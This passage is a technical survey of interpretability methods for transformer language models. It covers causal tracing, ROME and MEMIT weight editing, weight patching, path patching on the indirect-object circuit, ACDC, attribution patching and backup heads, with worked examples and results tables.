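The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation instead of three made total effects too small for tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still produce the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the original level. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution wherever a suitable prompt exists, and noise when no similar subject has the right number of tokens.

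### Probability or logit difference

The same contribution to the logits can look large or small on the probability scale. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit raises the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The choice of score can change which tokens show the largest effect. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the prompt, then divided the summed effect at the last subject token by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens.

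| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| token substitution | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With substitution as the corruption and probability as the metric, the last subject token has the largest effect, but with noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger effect. Part of the apparent evidence that a model recalls facts at the last subject token therefore comes from using probability as the metric.

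The layer that appears to matter can also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 Medium on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and plotted several metrics for the same experiment. The correct answer's rank improved sharply around layer 15, where its logit overtook those of the last competitors. Its probability rose sharply around layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there.

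Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.03 in the base run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. In the John and Mary task, two heads are known to lower the score of the right name. With substitution, patching found both heads when the effect was measured by logit difference, but only one when it was measured by probability.

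The logit difference can also be misleading. After substitution, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Noise provides no natural wrong answer to compare with, so Zhang and Nanda had to borrow one from the paired prompt.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

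Causal tracing is a form of denoising, so it shows that a value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising, the reverse patch, shows that the behaviour needs the value. The two can give different results. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND rule), patching one input has an effect only with noising. If either input is enough (an OR rule), patching one input has an effect only with denoising.

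Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its value saved from the clean run already reflects both words.

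If noise covers both "Space" and "Needle", restoring only "Needle" before the first layer leaves "Space" corrupted. By layer 15, the saved vector at "Needle" can include information that attention moved from "Space". Part of the early site's rise towards the middle layers may therefore show where the model combines the tokens of the name, rather than where it recalls the city. For a one-token subject, restoring the vector before the first layer must give the full effect, as in the gender experiments on GPT-2.

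The direction of the patch isn't always clear from the term "causal tracing". *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses it for a noising experiment, which patches a clean run and measures the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

### Tests on newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on 17 models (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025), using 100 facts that each model answers correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the MLPs in the early layers generally had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, attention in the early layers also had large effects.

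The severed-path test did not support a large role for attention in those models. The table shows what share of the indirect effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

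Choe and colleagues argue that information can travel around a severed attention layer, so they used a harsher test. They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered the count substantially in most Qwen models. The researchers conclude that these models recall facts more through attention than through MLPs.

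The results also fit a different division of labour, in which early attention gathers the parts of the name and the MLPs then recall the fact. Restoring attention would help because the MLPs need the whole name, and severing it would do little once a restored state already contains the name. Zeroing early attention would still be harmful. The three tests also give conflicting results outside the Qwen family. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, zeroing early attention clearly lowered the count, although the restoration map showed no clear effect of attention at that token.

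Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that MLPs were the main early site in Qwen2.5-7B and attention was secondary. They also traced LLaMA-3-8B and two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and let every token attend to every other. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLPs. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the last token of the subject's name is the only one in the name that can attend to all of it, but in a diffusion model every token of the name can. Left-to-right attention therefore cannot fully explain why the last token matters in LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch. Dream is weaker evidence for this because its training started from Qwen's weights.

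The effects in the diffusion models were much smaller. Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the total effect and split the facts into thirds by the model's confidence in the right answer. For the most confident third, the early site recovered 85.9% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 77.0% in Qwen, compared with 31.0% in LLaDA and 52.6% in Dream. Differences in confidence do not explain the gap, because among facts that both models of a pair answered with similar probability, LLaDA's peak was still 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

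## ROME's weight edit and its directions in key space

A patch changes a network's activations for a single run. Meng and colleagues wanted a lasting change at the early site they had found with causal tracing, so they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix so that the model states a new fact. They took the success of these edits as evidence that the matrix had stored the old fact. The edit has a reading direction and a writing direction, like a patch along a single coordinate.

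### The output matrix as a memory

An MLP's last step multiplies the vector of its neurons' activations, k, by an output matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call k a key and Wk a value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key would encode the subject, and the value would contain properties such as the city. In an earlier version of this idea, each neuron was a separate key, but in ROME a key is a pattern of activation across all the neurons, so it can point in any direction.

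The model for this is the linear associative memory, which dates from the 1970s. To store pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, one chooses the W that minimises the sum of the squared errors ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖². If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, the best W satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

The matrix C is, up to a constant factor, the covariance matrix of the stored keys without the mean subtracted. It measures how large the keys are in each direction and which of their entries tend to be large together.

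### Deriving the edit

Suppose we want a new matrix Ŵ that returns the value v\* for the key k\* and otherwise fits the stored pairs as well as possible. We then minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

1. The constraint has one equation for each output coordinate, so it needs a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative of ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*) to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
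2. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ.
3. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. Substituting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one.

The derivation assumes that training left W at the least-squares optimum for some list of keys and values, which is doubtful for a real language model, but the same formula follows without this assumption. Among all changes Δ to W that make the layer map k\* to v\*, the ROME edit has the smallest sum of squared changes ‖Δkᵢ‖² over the old keys. By this measure, it is the least disruptive such edit for any linear layer, whether or not the layer works as a memory, so its success is not in itself evidence for the key–value view.

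### Where k\*, v\* and C come from

To find k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token. The model generates the random words that precede the subject. Without these words, ROME's overall score in the main experiment fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME finds v\* by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector until the model predicts the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that changing an island's location doesn't make the model describe it as a university. This search changes no weights. It is in effect a patch that uses an optimised vector instead of a value from a source run.

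The true list of stored keys is unknown, so they estimate C from 100,000 key vectors collected at every kind of token in Wikipedia articles. The overall scale of C doesn't matter, because doubling C halves C⁻¹k\* and doubles Λ. For GPT-2 XL they edit layer 18, and one edit takes about two seconds.

### What the edit does to other keys

For any key k, the edited layer outputs

Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk.

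The reading direction, C⁻¹k\*, lies in the space of neuron activations, and the writing direction, Λ, lies in the residual stream. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe rank-one weight changes in general this way, as an added vector whose strength depends on an inner product with the activation. The edit's effect depends on the key itself at every token of every prompt, rather than on a comparison of two runs, as in a patch.

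Suppose a two-neuron memory stores two subjects, A with key (2, 1) and B with key (2, −1). Let W be the identity matrix, so each key equals its value. We want A's value to become (2, 5), so v\* − Wk\* = (0, 4).

The two keys give C = diag(8, 2), so the reading direction is C⁻¹k\* = (¼, ½). Its inner product with k\* is 1, so Λ = (0, 4), and the rows of Ŵ are (1, 0) and (1, 3). The edited matrix sends A to (2, 5), as required, and still sends B to (2, −1).

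A different C gives the same result for A but not for other keys. The table shows how much the second output coordinate changes.

| Key | C = diag(8, 2) | C = identity | C = diag(2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), subject A | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| (2, −1), subject B | 0 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| (1, −2), not stored | −3 | 0 | +1.4 |

With the identity matrix as C, the edit's reading direction is k\*, and B receives 60% of the change because its key resembles A's. The correct C tilts the reading direction away from what A and B have in common, but the edit then has more effect on the third key, which was not in the list. A real layer receives far more keys than it has neurons, so no reading direction can avoid them all, and C determines which ones it avoids.

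The reading direction depends on the text used to estimate C, not on the neurons' axes. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of every key, C becomes ACAᵀ and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k stays the same. But estimating C from computer code or another language would give an edit that works equally well on k\* and affects other keys differently.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same measure for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer is still more probable. The table gives the three scores as percentages, along with their harmonic mean, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2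 XL, each made separately.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

In GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL's output listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings. Other edits changed more than intended. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model's output described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

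The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". This may be because the edit's reading direction responds to the key for "Space Needle", and the MLP has a different key at the end of "Seattle".

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts and several layers. Their algorithm, MEMIT, replaces the strict condition Ŵk\* = v\* with a least-squares compromise between old and new keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between ROME's objective and MEMIT's. For a single fact, the reading direction is still C⁻¹k\*, but the layer makes only part of the change, and that part shrinks as the weight on the old keys grows. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the change over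 layers 3 to 8, updating them in order and giving each a roughly equal portion. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on a question-answering dataset, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell steadily when MEMIT made a long sequence of single edits to GPT-J.

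### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and at several tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in the causal traces. They concluded that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five adjacent MLP outputs at a time, and then edited each fact at nine different layers. Each edit's rewrite score is the rise in the probability of the false answer, divided by the largest possible rise. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts whose traces are strong at layer 6. The correlation between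 tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

They then measured how much of the variance in success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together.

| Editing task and method | Score | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insert a false fact, ROME | rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
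| insert a false fact, ROME | rephrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| insert a false fact, fine-tuning one layer | rewrite | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| erase the true fact, ROME | rewrite | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| force the true answer despite noise, fine-tuning five layers | rewrite | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left hardly any variation in success for tracing to explain. Success varies more in the other rows, but tracing still adds little to the explanation. The last row comes from a task they designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise on the subject and the same target answer. Its gain of 3.2 percentage points was the largest for the rewrite score across five editing tasks and four methods.

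Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails to predict success because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. They obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

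Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, but ROME also rewrote facts outside the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28. This is less surprising given how v\* is constructed. Gradient descent searches for a vector that produces the new answer from the edited layer, and a rank-one edit can make that layer return any vector for k\*. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the residual stream at that point can control the answer, but not whether the old fact was stored there.

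Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. In their view, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, which is a different question from where an edit would be most effective.

Studies from 2026 fit this view. Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there in two diffusion language models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working at layers well past those with strong tracing effects. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two averages can rise and fall together across layers even if tracing doesn't predict which facts are easier to edit at a given layer. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing edits directly.

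The layer that tracing picks can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for locating and editing facts, traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. For the Space Needle and Seattle, two phrasings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only two facts, and picking one best layer from a broad peak is bound to be unstable. But ROME edits exactly one layer, and the trace of a single prompt is not a stable way to choose it.

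### Edits that work at random locations

Editing could still support a claim about location if edits worked only at the proposed site. Wang and Veitch tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked far better at those heads than at 16 random ones.

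The advantage disappeared when they searched for the best edit at each location. They trained a rank-one change to the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream, and allowed it to write only through the chosen heads. At the selected heads, this edit made the model about as truthful and informative as training with no restriction on heads. At random sets of 16 heads, it often did as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, editing five matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy. The earlier contrast therefore came largely from using a weak edit.

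However, these edits are local only in where they write. In Wang and Veitch's formula, the restriction applies only to the writing vector, while the reading vector covers the outputs of all the heads in a layer. The strength of an edit at a random head can thus depend on information from other heads, so its success does not show that the edited head itself carries information about truthfulness. The experiment does show that success at a chosen site means little without a comparison with edits of equal quality elsewhere.

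### Copying weights between models

ROME is flexible because it fits the new value to the site. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copy existing weights. They take two models with the same architecture, a pretrained model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and give both the same prompt. They then replace the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron in the pretrained model with those from the instruction-tuned model, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes.

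For comparison, they use cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's activation instead of its weights. The source and base runs use the same prompt but different models. Let f(x, θ) be the output of a component with input x and weights θ, and let the subscripts b and s stand for the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model. The activation patch replaces f(x_b, θ_b) with f(x_s, θ_s), whereas the weight patch replaces it with f(x_b, θ_s). The copied activation can therefore include the effects of instruction tuning anywhere earlier in the network, while the weight patch transfers only the changes to the component's own weights.

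Suppose an early neuron multiplies its input by 1 in the pretrained model and by 3 in the tuned one, and a later head passes the result on unchanged in both. If the input is 1, the output is 1 in the pretrained model and 3 in the tuned one. Copying either component's activation from the tuned model into the pretrained one raises the output to 3. Copying the neuron's weights does the same, but copying the head's weights leaves the output at 1. Activation patching alone would make the head look as important as the neuron, even though fine-tuning didn't change the head.

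To measure effects on long replies, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference that an instruction makes to the tuned model's residual stream at one layer. They scored each patch by how far it moved the pretrained model's activation towards this direction. On a task that requires replies in capital letters, activation patching picked out mainly heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while weight patching picked out mainly neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads to the pretrained model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons also did damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that these neurons carry what training added, and that the heads collect and route it.

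They also traced backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, looking for the neurons that feed into them. Across six tasks in the same model, weight patching had also found an average of 35% of these neurons. This is weaker support than it seems, because the backward search also scores neurons by their weight changes, which makes an overlap more likely.

A weight patch carries over only the differences between two models, just as a patch between two prompts carries over only the differences between them. If both models store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, swapping their weights will not reveal where either one stores it. The result also depends on the direction that defines the score. Sun and colleagues could extract a sufficiently reliable direction for only six of the tasks in their benchmark and left out the rest.

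## Patching heads, paths and edges

When an experimenter patches an attention head, every later layer receives the changed output, so a large effect doesn't show which of those layers used it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* by patching a single connection between two components and leaving the others unchanged. They used this method, called path patching, to work out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence. Later methods automated the search for important connections and used gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it.

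### Indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people and then repeats one of them. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates. The model's logit for the indirect object was higher than its logit for the subject in 99.3% of sentences, and by 3.56 on average across all of them. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as right only if it beats every other token, not just the other name.

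Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They identified 26 attention heads that perform most of this computation. The table lists the main classes of heads.

| Heads | Token at which they act | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
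| Induction heads | second "John" | attend to the token after the first "John" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | last | attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | last | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | last | attend to names and lower their logits |

The name movers are the copying heads whose attention became divided in Zhang and Nanda's experiment with noise.

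### Path patching

A path runs from a sender, the head whose output the experimenter changes, to a receiver, the component that the change may affect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the base prompt is an IOI sentence. The source prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, so no name appears twice. The experimenter measures how a head influences the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, as follows.

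1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output set to its source-run value. Hold every other head's output at its base-run value, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the base prompt once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the saved ones. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

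Freezing the other heads in step 2 prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. The sender can still affect the receiver through MLPs, so a "direct" path here is one that passes through no other head. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the paths from each head to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, and rose sharply for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which they called negative name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching the paths into those heads' values led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

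They also tested the proposed roles in other ways. If a name mover attended entirely to a name, its output would put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Under the proposed mechanism, repeating both names should also confuse the model. When they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas a sentence that repeated John's name lowered it to 0.4%.

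### The edge as the unit

Let r_b be the residual stream that a receiver reads in the base run, and let a_b and a_s be one sender's contribution to that sum in the base and source runs. If the MLPs are frozen too, path patching gives one receiver the input

r_b + (a_s − a_b),

while every other component still receives r_b. This is the same difference that patching the whole head would bring over, but it reaches only one reader. The unit is now the edge from the sender to the receiver.

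*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network to explain how to isolate such an edge. A component f₀ adds its output to the input x, giving A = f₀(x) + x. Another component, f₁, reads A, and the network outputs f₁(A) + A. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 in the base run and 2 in the source run. The base output is 12.

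| Where f₀'s source-run value goes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| everywhere | 30 | +18 |
| only to f₁ | 28 | +16 |
| only to the final sum | 14 | +2 |

Ordinary patching gives f₀ a single score of 18, and path patching divides that score between two edges. To do this for any network, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each route from input to output its own copy of the components along it. The experimenter hypothesizes which routes matter and feeds the source input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

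They applied the test to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, looking at induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. The usual explanation is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The routes in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding routes for longer matches and for other uses of the current token raised the figure to 55.2%. Allowing for one head's tendency to repeat earlier tokens even without a matching sequence raised it to 73.5%.

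Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and amplifies it. Patching components one at a time shows that A and B matter in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

The effects that path patching can detect still depend on the source prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered this to 82.5%, but taking the head's input from a prompt with a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps detect that N is a number, which is true in both prompts.

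### Searching for edges automatically

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the sender's contribution with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this moves the predicted probabilities away from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently.

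One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

The results depended heavily on the corrupted data. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result. This can happen, for example, when either of two edges is enough, because ACDC can remove the first one it tests with little effect on the output but must then keep the other. The comparison with circuits found by hand also has a weakness, because researchers had found most of those circuits by patching.

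### Estimating patches from gradients

Testing edges individually requires a separate run for each. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with a linear approximation. Let m(h) be the score, such as the logit difference, when the site has activation h and the rest of the input is the base prompt. Let w be the gradient of m at h_b, and let Δ = h_s − h_b. For a small enough Δ,

m(h_s) − m(h_b) ≈ w·Δ.

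A forward pass on each prompt gives Δ at every site, and one backward pass on the base prompt gives w at every site. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt has 120,000 combinations of head and position. Ordinary patching needs a forward pass for each combination, whereas attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes in total. Nanda therefore estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster in this case.

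Linearity also means that the scores of the heads in a layer sum to the score of the whole attention layer. Scores don't add up this way across layers, because later heads' outputs depend on those of earlier heads. Rotating the basis doesn't affect the estimate for a whole site, but it can change how that estimate is divided among coordinates.

An edge's estimated effect is the inner product of the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy remove the edges with the smallest estimated effects and claim better results than all earlier automated methods (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

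The approximation gets worse as the patch gets larger. Suppose m = h₁h₂, with h_b = (1, 2) and h_s = (3, 1). The gradient at h_b is (2, 1) and Δ is (2, −1), so the estimate w·Δ is 3, but the patch raises m by only 1. If Δ were a tenth as large, the estimate would be 0.3 and the true change 0.28. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as a head's output and bad for the whole residual stream.

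Two other kinds of error can make an important component look irrelevant.

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose that a head chooses between two tokens and that the base-run attention score of the first is higher by 8. The head gives that token 99.97% of its attention, and a small change in the scores hardly matters. If a patch reverses the gap to −8, the attention moves almost entirely to the other token, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a shift of only 0.5 percentage points.
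- **Cancelling terms.** Suppose that a head's output h raises the score by h, while a later component reads h and lowers the score by tanh(h), which levels off near 1. At h = 0 the two slopes cancel, so the estimate is zero. Raising h to 2 nevertheless raises the score by 1.04.

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components: saturated attention and cancelling terms. It modifies the method to handle both and gives a way to bound the remaining misses. When attention is saturated, an experimenter can compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. Blocking the gradient through some later layers helps with cancelling terms, because it shows what the head contributes by the other routes. In the example, ignoring the later component gives an estimate of 2, which is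 too high but no longer zero.

Another correction averages the gradient over several points between h_b and h_s. With enough points, the inner product of this average with Δ closely approximates the true effect of the patch. The table uses five points, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way from h_b to h_s.

| Case | True effect | w·Δ | With the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| product of two coordinates | 1 | 3 | 1 |
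| saturated attention (change in weight) | −1.00 | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| cancelling terms | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |

Moving each site separately from h_b to h_s would again require separate runs. Interpolating the model's input instead moves all sites together and needs only a few passes, but the result is no longer exact for any single site. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution with averaged gradients to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully.

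Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-scoring sites with real patches. This check can identify components whose scores are too high, but not those that attribution patching missed.

### Backup heads

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues disabled them all at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them, head 10.7, began to favour the right answer. They suspect that this compensation results from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

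Path patching to the logits had shown large effects for the same name movers because it froze all the other heads, so no backup could respond. Disabling the name movers let the later heads recompute their outputs, so the backups could respond. A head can therefore have a large direct effect on the output even though removing it may barely change the output.

The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution, so about 30% remains visible. They compare a head and its backup to the two inputs of an OR gate.

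Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues kept only their 26 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, but its performance fell much more than the full model's when they removed more heads from both. The larger circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst sets to remove, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

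### When a patch suffices but ablation shows no need

Patching and ablation can disagree even if removing one component doesn't change what the others contribute. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this for components that add to a score whose sign determines the answer. If a component contributes c_b in the base run and c_s in the source run, patching it changes the base run's score by the difference, c_s − c_b, while deleting it removes its whole contribution, a change of −c_b.

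In one of Khemais's examples, two components each contribute −½ in the base run and 1 in the source run.

| Intervention on the base run | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | negative |
| patch either component | ½ | positive |
| delete either component | −½ | negative |

Either patch alone flips the answer, but neither deletion does. Conversely, a component that contributes −2 in both runs has no effect when patched, but deleting it could flip the answer.

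This additive model does not account for how deleting a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. In Khemais's experiments on small transformers, it predicted the effects of deletion less accurately when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used both interventions to choose heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two words. The removal score is the share of this effect that disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero. The recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the effect by substituting average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts. A perfect score is 1 for each.

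| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery | Sum | Sum for heads ranked by individual patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

Testing heads together gave better sets than ranking them by their individual patches, and the gap was smallest where one head was enough. Some advantage was expected because the joint search optimises this sum. The method also found heads that matter outside these artificial prompts. Disabling eight heads chosen on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task about conflicting written reports, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers.

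### Inside a head's output

Head outputs alone can carry an abstract rule. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2-2B patterns of three tokens in which the last repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Copying the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%, and copying from a run with ABB examples made the model give the ABB answer to the same prompt.

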